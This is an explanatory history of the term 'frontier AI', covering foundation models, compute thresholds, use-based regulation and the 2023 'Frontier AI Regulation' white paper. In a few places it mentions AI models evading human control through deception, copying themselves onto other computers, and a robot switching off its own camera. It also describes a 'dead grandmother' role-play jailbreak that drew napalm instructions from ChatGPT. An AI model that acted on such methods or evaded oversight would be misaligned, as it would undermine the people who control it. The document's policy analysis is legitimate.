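# Frontier AI Safety: How the Term Arose and How Companies and Governments Adopted It

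## How AI was described and regulated before 2023

Companies and governments call the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time "frontier AI" when they treat them as a distinct safety problem. The term became official vocabulary in 2023 and now appears in American state law as well as company pledges. Before then, most public policy on AI was based on how a system affected people, for example in hiring or in court, with little attention to how capable the system was. This approach made sense while developers built most systems for a single job, but less so once one model could do thousands.

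### One model, many uses

An older spam filter is a typical one-job system. People labelled e-mails as spam or not spam, and the model learned only that distinction. From about 2018, language researchers increasingly worked in two stages. They first trained one large model on an enormous and varied body of text, which they called pretraining, and then adapted it to particular jobs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), named the results "foundation models" and defined them as models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

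Pretraining needs no human labels and works on almost any text, so a developer can use a large share of the web. A program hides a word in a sentence and the model predicts it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the next prediction slightly better. Adapting the model afterwards costs much less. A developer can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the job, or can simply write an instruction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and could do many tasks passably from a written instruction alone. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained it specifically to work that way or expected the ability to appear.

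So a company that wants a tool for summarising medical notes can rent access to an existing model and write the instruction, rather than build its own model. Foundation models also entered products that people already used. By 2021, Google's search engine, which had some four billion users, relied in part on BERT, an early foundation model. The Stanford researchers saw a danger in relying on so few models. Almost all the best language systems of the time were adapted from a handful of models, and any flaw in one of those passed to everything that developers built on it.

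Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to build such a model, which is very large. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Each guess and each correction involves the model's parameters, so the total rises with both the size of the model and the amount of text. Because compute measures an input to training, it does not directly show what the finished model can do.

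Training compute was, however, easy to count, and it grew steadily. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated it for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010 it doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with improvements in computer chips. After that it doubled about every six months, growing about fourfold each year instead of about one and a half times. Around late 2015 a group of corporate models appeared that used 10 to 100 times more compute than their contemporaries, and by 2022 the largest were approaching 10^24 operations. The researchers weren't confident that these models formed a separate trend, because they had data on fewer than twenty of them.

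A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, and legislators later relied on this when they wrote compute thresholds into law. In 2022 compute still looked like a fairly dependable guide to capability, but it has since become a weaker one because better methods get more out of each operation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, saw this as bad news for any international agreement that would police AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

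### Rules about uses

Use-based regulation sets duties according to what an AI system is used for, such as hiring or policing, rather than how capable the underlying model is. Most official texts on AI before 2023 took this approach or leaned towards it.

An early international example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's 36 members and six other states adopted the text in May 2019, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The OECD asked developers and operators to manage risks including bias and threats to privacy, digital security and safety. It also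 wanted people adversely affected by an automated decision to get an explanation plain enough to let them challenge it. Almost every duty was to be applied as appropriate to the context, so a film recommender and a parole tool could call for very different safeguards even if they used the same mathematics.

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which appeared in October 2022, went further into particular harms. Its drafters pointed to patient-care systems that had proved unsafe or biased, to hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old discrimination, and to the tracking of people without their knowledge. Against these they set five protections:

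- safe and effective systems;
- freedom from algorithmic discrimination;
- control over one's own data;
- notice that an automated system is in use, with an explanation of its decisions;
- a human alternative, where appropriate, for people who want to opt out.

The scope of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights matters most for what came later. The Blueprint covered automated systems with the potential to meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whatever their technical capability. The stated reasons for leaving out capability were that capabilities and definitions change too fast, and that crude tools can do the same damage as advanced ones. This scope includes a simple scoring formula that denies someone a mortgage, but arguably not a very powerful model that nobody has yet put to a consequential use, though "potential" could be read broadly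 enough to include it.

Neither text could compel companies to act. The Blueprint carried a disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The HR Policy Association quoted this disclaimer to its members, with emphasis, in *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 was the serious attempt to give the approach legal force, and it placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses.

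### AI ethics and AI safety

For years, researchers in AI ethics had been reporting most of the harms named in these documents. They studied systems already in use and looked at who was harmed when those systems made mistakes. In a well-known example, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard benchmark of faces and 86.2% of another, so a program could score well overall while doing badly on darker-skinned people.

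AI ethics researchers also criticized the largest models specifically, a fact that later accounts of the dispute tend to overlook. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They objected to the energy used in training because the resulting climate damage falls first on the people who gain least from the technology. They argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant views, and that the collections had grown too large to document properly. They also warned that readers attribute understanding to fluent text when there is none behind it.

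AI safety began with a different worry, that people might build a very capable system and fail to make it do what they meant. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the possibility that future machines far more intelligent than people would end human life. Much of the technical work was more practical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. If the robot's designers reward it only for finishing quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera. The researchers also wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy and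 fairness. They considered accidents a different class of problem, but didn't present them as more important.

Relations between the communities were often worse than that. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, described a "near-term" camp, which called the other side's fears overblown and a distraction from real problems, and a "long-term" camp, some of whose members thought their own problems were far more important than any others. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. For instance, someone who studies the lasting effects of today's crude systems on inequality fits neither camp. The labels also led people to dispute claims their opponents hadn't made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts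 put superhuman AI far off, but Bostrom's argument had never depended on its being close.

Roytburg and Miller found some quantitative evidence for the split. In 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined researchers on the same side. The two sides don't seem fully separate, though, since about half of the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers had work that matched keywords from both fields.

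### Why language models strained use-based rules

Anthropic staff brought together concerns from both communities in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue for AI ethics. They argued that large models are predictable in one respect and unpredictable in another, and that this combination makes them difficult to oversee.

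Developers can forecast a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss follows a power law when they increase compute, data and parameters in the right proportions, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by about the same percentage. A company can therefore estimate what a larger model will cost and how much better it will be on average, which makes the investment much less risky.

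Particular skills improve less smoothly than the average. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On a broad knowledge test where guessing would score 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the season's average. They thought such jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but weren't especially rare. Some of the abruptness may come from the scoring, since a sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. This matters for the science, but it is less reassuring to a regulator, because users also need the whole answer to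 be right.

Other abilities go unnoticed because nobody has asked for them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything. To show how a harmful use might be discovered this way, the Anthropic researchers had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the researchers thought no language model should do. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared the results with those of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that journalists had found to be racially biased.

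The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants. The COMPAS ratio was 1.92, though the model made fewer such errors overall. Its developers had not set out to build a tool for the courts, but the model could be used as one, and it showed a racial bias like that of COMPAS.

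Use-based rules could still have applied here. If a court had adopted the model to score defendants, the court's system would have met the Blueprint's test. The rules were harder to apply before deployment, when the White House wanted systems tested for their intended uses and for reasonably foreseeable unintended ones. The maker of a hiring tool can list those uses, but the maker of a general language model either can't or can only write a list so long and vague that it gives testers little to work with. A firm that builds a product on a rented model can test its own product but usually can't repair the underlying model. A year earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had made the related point that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a model that might be used anywhere.

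Ganguli and colleagues proposed remedies that mostly concerned the model and its developer. They wanted developers to "red team" their models before release, which means deliberately attacking them to find harmful behaviour. They also wanted governments to monitor what deployed systems can do, and academics to get enough computing power to study large models independently. These proposals were compatible with rules about how AI is used, but they required some way to identify which models deserved the extra attention.

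### The names on offer

"Foundation model" described a model by its place in a supply chain, as something others build on. Bommasani and colleagues chose the term because such a model is unfinished and because a bad foundation endangers whatever is built on it. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the approach also worked for images and other data, and "general-purpose model" because it obscured the need for adaptation. The term set no minimum level of ability, so it covered both BERT, with 340 million parameters, and GPT-3, with about five hundred times as many.

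The term "general-purpose AI" emphasized breadth. By 2023, the draft EU AI Act used it for systems that people could adapt to many applications beyond those their designers had in mind. The post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, written that year for people working on extreme risks, suggested that the term might sound less speculative than "artificial general intelligence", which could help or hurt depending on the context. It also noted that the term covered both GPT-4 and hypothetical systems far more advanced than GPT-4.

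"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, referred to future systems. OpenAI defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which left open how to recognise one. According to the same post, many people found the term off-putting because it sounded like science fiction, and some in AI ethics considered it marketing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to regret the term, saying that GPT-3 was already general but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI. An official in 2022 who was worried about the few strongest models could choose between a term that also covered hundreds of weaker ones and AGI, which described systems that did not yet exist.

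## Where the phrase came from

By the autumn of 2023 officials had settled on "frontier AI" as the term for the few most powerful models, and some observers thought it had come from a company. On 16 October the British government announced the agenda for an international summit on "the risks of Frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, responded on social media that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda, and that "the term 'Frontier AI' was coined by Open AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for his source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper from that July with a few OpenAI employees among its many authors, but he understood that the phrase was older.

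Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, read this exchange and looked for earlier examples of the phrase. *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on her blog Making Science Public, shows that Stilgoe was wrong about the words themselves. The documents from that spring are better evidence of whether he was right about what people meant by them in 2023.

### A search for earlier uses

Nerlich started with the Oxford English Dictionary, which had no entry for "frontier AI" but did have one for "frontier" as an adjective, meaning at the forefront of research or technology. The entry gave two examples. In 1955, the American magazine *Ordnance* called research "the lifeblood of frontier technology" and gave guided missiles as an example of such technology. A tweet from August 2018 listed artificial intelligence, blockchain and biometrics among frontier technologies that might help with development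 and health problems.

She then searched Nexis, a news database, for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence". Most of the hundreds of hits were irrelevant, such as articles calling AI the next or final frontier. Skimming the results from 2006 onwards, she found the first relevant examples in 2018. On 12 March that year, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised that China would train experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was "leading the way on frontier AI research such as deep learning".

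In Scopus, a database of academic articles, she found nine results for the shorter phrase and three for the longer one. The earliest article for each came from Chinese researchers in 2019, one about medicine and the other about finance. The finance article's "frontier artificial intelligence technologies" included expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. Companies were already selling these in the 1980s, so "frontier" there seems to mean little more than "advanced".

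Nerlich described these early meanings as quite neutral, and the dictionary's as positive. That looks right, although regulation was already a concern. Wan also promised research into laws on privacy, employment and national security, and the medical article asked for special guidelines because of the ethical problems that frontier AI would raise in health care. But none of the passages describes a system as dangerous because it is so capable. The grammar also differs from later usage. In the 2018 examples "frontier" mostly describes the research, so "frontier AI research" just means advanced research on AI. By late 2023 "frontier AI" was the name of a distinct class of models.

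Nerlich found several earlier examples, enough to refute a claim of coinage, but her search can't establish who did coin the phrase. Nexis covers news and Scopus covers academic publishing, whereas trade vocabulary is more likely to start in company blogs, preprints, forum posts or conversation. She also didn't search for "frontier model", the form used in some of the most important documents of 2023. The cluster of Chinese sources could mean that Chinese speakers used the phrase first, or only that translators chose "frontier" for *qianyan*, a common Chinese word for the leading edge of a field. Nerlich noted that this needed more research. Her results also don't connect these articles to the people who wrote about AI policy five years later, who may have chosen an ordinary adjective independently.

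### Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier

The change of sense is visible by 8 March 2023, when Anthropic, founded two years earlier, set out its strategy in *Core views on AI safety*. It wrote that a major reason it existed was that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". The quotation marks around "frontier" are Anthropic's, and suggest that the company didn't expect every reader to know the usage. It dropped them in the heading of the same passage, "The role of frontier models in empirical safety". The document never defines "frontier", and uses "frontier models" more or less interchangeably with "large models".

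Anthropic granted that one could imagine doing useful safety experiments on small models only. It thought the real situation was different, partly because large models change suddenly and in kind, as its own staff had argued the year before. It added four more specific reasons:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
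- Some safety methods work only on large models. Two examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.
- Researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow, since the models they worry about are future ones.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

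Anthropic also warned that research done in the name of safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's. As a compromise, it had trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. It began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

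These reasons make a better case for studying the largest models than for founding a company to build them. That December, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan submitted *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) to the US Senate. It repeated much of the March argument almost word for word, but it addressed this problem in a footnote. Kaplan wrote that nominal access to someone else's model is not enough, because work on a model's internals and training requires developing models in-house. This is a fair objection to renting a model through the usual commercial interface, but a weaker one to an arrangement in which a developer or a government lets outside researchers work on the model itself. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in the conclusion.

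In this argument, the frontier is where safety researchers ought to be. Anthropic expected that frontier models might be dangerous, but a model counted as frontier because of its capability, and the research was supposed to find out whether it was dangerous.

### Three texts from May 2023

On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for special rules for the strongest models in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, he opened by suggesting that the government license and test "AI models above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy demanded concrete reforms, Altman proposed independent audits, an agency to grant and withdraw licences, and tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

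Senator Jon Ossoff said a law would have to define what it covered. Altman replied that the easiest threshold to set was an amount of training compute, which would have to move up or down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to set. Asked for examples, he gave the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and not on start-ups and open-source developers. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for what models might become able to do on the way to artificial general intelligence, not for what they could do at the time.

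These proposals contain most of what governments later attached to "frontier AI", but Altman didn't use the word "frontier" in any of them. The closest he came was "bleeding edge capabilities". The transcript of one answer is missing the end of a sentence about the few companies able to make models "at the true", so he may have said "frontier" there, but it was not his name for the models he wanted licensed. This would have been a good occasion for OpenAI to promote a new term if it had one.

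Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, as the draft EU AI Act mostly did, rather than the underlying technology. Hirono doubted that this could work when people could ask the same tool for a joke or for something close to election fraud. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported licensing but warned of regulatory capture, in which rules that only big companies can afford to follow keep small ones out. Altman's exemption for smaller developers was one possible answer to that worry. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing didn't last. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he told lawmakers that "none of this is rocket science" and urged them to keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance.

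Eight days after the 2023 hearing, a group of researchers did use the word and came close to defining it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), they proposed that developers test whether general-purpose models are capable of causing extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whether they are inclined to cause it. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-attack, deception, help with weapons and the ability to spread to other computers. They thought that rules about uses would not be enough, because a model with dangerous enough capabilities could do harm even in an application that looked harmless.

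Shevlane and colleagues "loosely define the 'frontier'" by two conditions. A frontier model must be "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". It must also differ from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities, so a close copy of last year's best model might not qualify. The definition is based on the state of the art, so a model can meet both conditions without being dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that measuring "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which tests to count.

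The May paper's next sentence presented danger as a consequence: "frontier models are uniquely risky". More capable models can do more things, including harmful ones, and researchers understand novel models less well. Neither Anthropic's post nor Altman's proposals had linked the word to risk so directly. Six weeks later, the July paper took the short further step of putting the danger into the definition itself. Ten of the May paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, and the rest came from universities and research organisations. Stilgoe was therefore wrong to name OpenAI, but his suspicion that the industry had a large part in the new usage is better supported.

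The most famous text of that month did not use the word "frontier". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement refers only to "AI" and does not specify which systems. That may have helped to attract signatures, but the term was too broad to base a law on, because it also covers spam filters.

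### Reasons for using or avoiding it

After the phrase caught on, people who worked on extreme risks had to decide whether to adopt it. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, written after the July definition, calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment. It also gives some evidence that the word "frontier" is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. John F. Kennedy called his programme the New Frontier, and a recent science funding bill was named the Endless Frontier Act. However, one person consulted for the post associated the word with American expansion and colonialism.

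A more practical worry was that industry had converged on the term. In July four companies had named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum, so using the word might make people seem more sympathetic to industry. The post recommended "advanced AI" by default, describing it as neutral and free of jargon, though speakers would have to explain how advanced they meant. One colleague suggested "highly capable foundation model" as a near-synonym. Microsoft had used that phrase in a policy paper in May, and people following the EU's negotiations already knew the term "foundation model".

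Another objection, this one of substance, was that models behind the frontier can also become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and more people will be able to get hold of them. For the same reason, according to the post, the July definition didn't match the usual meaning. A danger-based definition asks whether a model could have capabilities that threaten public safety. Under that definition, a model released in 2030 that would have been frightening in 2023 but is mediocre for its time could still be frontier AI, while under a state-of-the-art definition it isn't. Another colleague used "frontier AI" for the most advanced systems and "high-risk systems" for the most dangerous, reasoning that the two groups wouldn't perfectly coincide.

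This is a small sample of one writer and three commenters from a single community, who were judging a word that companies had already adopted. Their comments are good evidence of how insiders heard the word, but not of why anyone first chose it.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a broader review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, found the same split in meaning. It distinguishes three ways of defining a frontier model: by training compute, by capability relative to other models, or by specific dangerous capabilities. It finds problems with each. Compute is only a proxy for capability, and fixed technical thresholds can become outdated quickly. American export controls of the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, and the definition needed six updates within a decade. A definition based on relative capability also needs constant updating, and it stops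 covering harmful models once more capable ones overtake them. A list of dangerous capabilities is more stable, but regulators need tests that can detect or predict those capabilities in advance.

The sense of "frontier" that implies danger is still in use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from November 2026, describes frontier AI as systems at the limit of capability that may bring major risks which are hard to foresee or contain. It sets no compute threshold, and it extends the term to AI agents and to robots built on such models. But the older sense is also still in use, and it could matter in court. As *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, judges in many countries read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists intend. If a legislature used "frontier AI" in a statute without defining it, a judge who consulted the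 Oxford English Dictionary would find the definition "pioneering, innovative", which doesn't mention danger.

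## The July 2023 paper that defined frontier AI

On 6 July 2023 OpenAI posted *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that made danger part of the definition of frontier AI. It proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable foundation models, find out more about how companies develop them, and perhaps require a licence to release or even train one. Much of what companies and governments later did about frontier AI follows this outline. But the 24 people listed as authors did not agree on which models the term should cover, and they left others to write the law itself.

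### Who wrote it

Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who was also at the University of Toronto. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Two more authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft, so a third of the authors had ties to these three companies. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, but two were at the law firm Akin Gump and one was at the research arm of Cohere, another developer of language models.

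This count probably understates OpenAI's part, because two of the three people credited with a significant contribution that included writing and research, Leung and O'Keefe, were from OpenAI. The third was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

According to a note on the first page, the listed authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim. Some may only have commented on a draft or attended a workshop about it, so readers can't tell which of them favoured licences, for example. In a summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and two co-authors, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, accepted that the companies' involvement would make people suspect bias and called the suspicion "healthy".

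### What the definition includes

*Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models", with the further condition that they "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The harm in question is serious physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. Anderljung and his co-authors didn't know exactly where to draw the line, but gave four examples of capabilities that might cross it:

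- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading very persuasive disinformation, tailored to each recipient, with little instruction from the user;
- attacking computer systems with unprecedented skill, to the point of causing a catastrophe;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities because some of the proposed duties, such as testing before release, have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. This makes the definition vague, because almost any large new model could turn out to be dangerous. The paper's appendix narrows the group to models that there is "good reason to believe" could be dangerous, but doesn't specify how strong that reason must be.

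The definition leaves out narrow models, such as one built to find more toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens. Someone who builds such a model either intends the harm or can foresee it, so other laws should already apply and a court can more easily hold that person liable. The exclusion is reasonable, but some of the evidence for the chemical weapons example came from a narrow drug-discovery system, which the definition would leave out. When researchers told that system to look for toxic molecules, it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. A foundation model that somebody could fine-tune to do the same would count as frontier AI.

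A capability is dangerous in this sense only if the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. Weapon instructions that anyone can already look up don't qualify. Better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could make a model less dangerous and eventually take it out of the category.

The co-authors wrote that the foundation models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous, so when the paper came out, frontier AI was quite possibly a category with no released models in it. They thought regulators should assume that the next generation of models might qualify, because nobody could predict when the capabilities would arrive. Under the definition that Shevlane and colleagues had offered six weeks earlier, the category could not be empty, since some model is always close to the best.

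### From three problems to three remedies

Many existing and proposed rules applied to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and his co-authors thought these rules were valuable but would probably miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons.

They called the first reason the unexpected capabilities problem. Ganguli and colleagues had already described how particular skills can appear suddenly as models grow. The July paper added that a model's abilities also change after release, when customers fine-tune it, connect it to tools such as search engines, or find better ways to prompt it. For example, telling a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its answers. Anderljung and Anton Korinek, who both worked on the July paper, wrote in a January 2024 article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation* that nobody discovered this until nine months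 after GPT-3 became widely available to researchers. Tests before release can therefore reveal some of a model's abilities, but can't establish their upper limit.

All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of the suddenness, but "Frontier AI Regulation" argues that it is often unclear beforehand which form of partial credit would predict the result that matters. For example, a wrong answer to a sum could earn partial credit because the number is close or because only one step went wrong, and the two methods can give different forecasts.

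The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023 one user got instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Even a model that followed its rules perfectly would often lack the context to tell whether a request was harmful. For example, a propagandist may ask for much the same persuasive copy as a company writing an internal newsletter.

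The third is the proliferation problem. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to create one. Copies also spread quickly. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it publicly within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original. Someone may also steal a model before its release.

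These problems make one another worse. A company could withhold a dangerous model if it knew about the danger, and could withdraw a faulty one if nobody else had a copy. If it can do neither, criminals or hostile governments may have the capability before anyone else notices it, and rules for hospitals and police forces won't restrain them. Anderljung and his co-authors concluded that regulation should begin while a company is developing the model. They proposed three building blocks:

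- **Standards.** Governments would bring together AI ethics and safety experts, academics, companies and consumer representatives to agree on safe practice. At a minimum, developers would assess risks, let outside experts test the model, decide on release according to the results, and keep watching afterwards.
- **Visibility.** Regulators would learn what companies were building through disclosure rules, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers.
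- **Compliance.** This could start with voluntary certification, continue with an authority able to name and fine offenders, and go as far as licences.

A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new medicine, but a licence to develop one is more unusual. The case for it was that thieves can steal unreleased models, and that companies use models internally and give them to hired testers well before launch. The United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and registration for most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens.

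The paper reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where other methods looked inadequate, and did not call for them immediately. It said they could be excessive for the models of 2023. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed whether licensing was yet warranted or feasible among their open questions.

### Linking risk to release

The proposed standards would sort models into four levels of assessed risk. All the examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* involve biology.

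| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer primary-school and some secondary-school questions about biology | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that can read and summarise large amounts of research as well as a person, but has no new ideas | Keep copies from high-risk parties and monitor closely, perhaps for a year |
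| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines, but can also predict pathogens that would escape them | Release it with strong safeguards, possibly for beneficial uses only |
| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pathogen as harmful as COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself | Don't release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

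In the vaccine assistant example, the developer would test for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately afterwards, and would ask outside specialists to do the same. If they found that the model could predict pathogens able to escape a vaccine, it would go into the third level. The developer might then check customers' identities, limit fine-tuning, and offer the model only to vaccine researchers. A lighter assessment would follow roughly every three months.

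If a later assessment found that users had connected the assistant to laboratory services and that it could now order a dangerous pathogen by itself, the assistant would move to the fourth level and the developer would have to withdraw it. The developer can do that if customers reach the model through the company's servers, but not if they have downloaded copies. The co-authors therefore advised against openly releasing potentially dangerous models until someone could show that doing so was safe, although they described open release in general as an important public good.

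The four levels look more precise than the tests available in 2023 could justify. The paper itself described evaluation methods as being at an early stage, with much depending on the individual tester's technique. In November 2023, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* cautioned policymakers that turning phrases like "dangerous capabilities" into requirements involves value judgements and is sometimes technically impossible. The lowest level is also hard to reach. A model belongs there only if severe harm is "incredibly unlikely" even after substantial later improvements, and nobody can predict those improvements well (the unexpected capabilities problem).

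### Danger or the state of the art

Some of the authors, whom the paper doesn't identify, wanted to define frontier AI by the state of the art. They would have applied the term to the development of novel and broad capabilities. A regulator might recognise these, for instance, by looking for models trained with more compute than any already deployed.

A danger-based definition keeps the law focused on its purpose, since nobody faces extra rules just for building a capable model. But a regulator has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply, and the rules exist largely to make that judgement. A state-of-the-art definition avoids this circularity, though it may cover new models that are harmless, and it stops covering dangerous models once they are no longer state of the art.

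Appendix A considered how either idea might work as law. The co-authors wanted developers to know before training whether a planned model would fall under the rules, which is hard to tell if danger is the only test. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as knowledge improved. But the list might be too rigid for a fast-moving field, or the regulator might keep adding to it until it burdened ordinary development. A legislature could limit these additions by specifying what the regulator should consider, such as the scale and probability of harm, although estimates of both would be contentious. Even a good list wouldn't show which planned training runs might produce the capabilities on it, so a danger-based law would also need a measurable sign of danger.

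The simplest such sign is a fixed amount of training compute, and the appendix used 10^26 operations as an example. Developers can calculate this figure in advance, and reaching it would have cost around $100 million or more, which exempts small companies and universities. Because training methods become more efficient, *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested lowering the threshold by formula, much as governments adjust sums of money in law for inflation. It also considered light rules for models somewhat below the threshold, since someone might train an openly released one further.

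The other option was to compare new models with the most capable ones already shown to be safe, and to regulate only those expected to be more capable. This would follow progress closely, and the rules would cover fewer models as regulators learned more. But a model that uses less compute than a safe one may be more capable because of better data or a new algorithm, and a regulator could identify such a model only with detailed and commercially sensitive information. The co-authors found none of the approaches fully satisfying and made no firm recommendation.

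Tim Fist, one of the 24, soon argued publicly for the state-of-the-art approach. He and Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, held workshops on the question that summer and reported on them in *Regulating the AI Frontier*. They thought it more practical to regulate models at or beyond the current limit because uncertainty about what such models can do most needs attention. A "thin" frontier would include only unprecedented models, while a "thicker" one would also include models slightly behind them. They also expected companies to game a threshold based on compute alone, much as many people split large payments because American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000.

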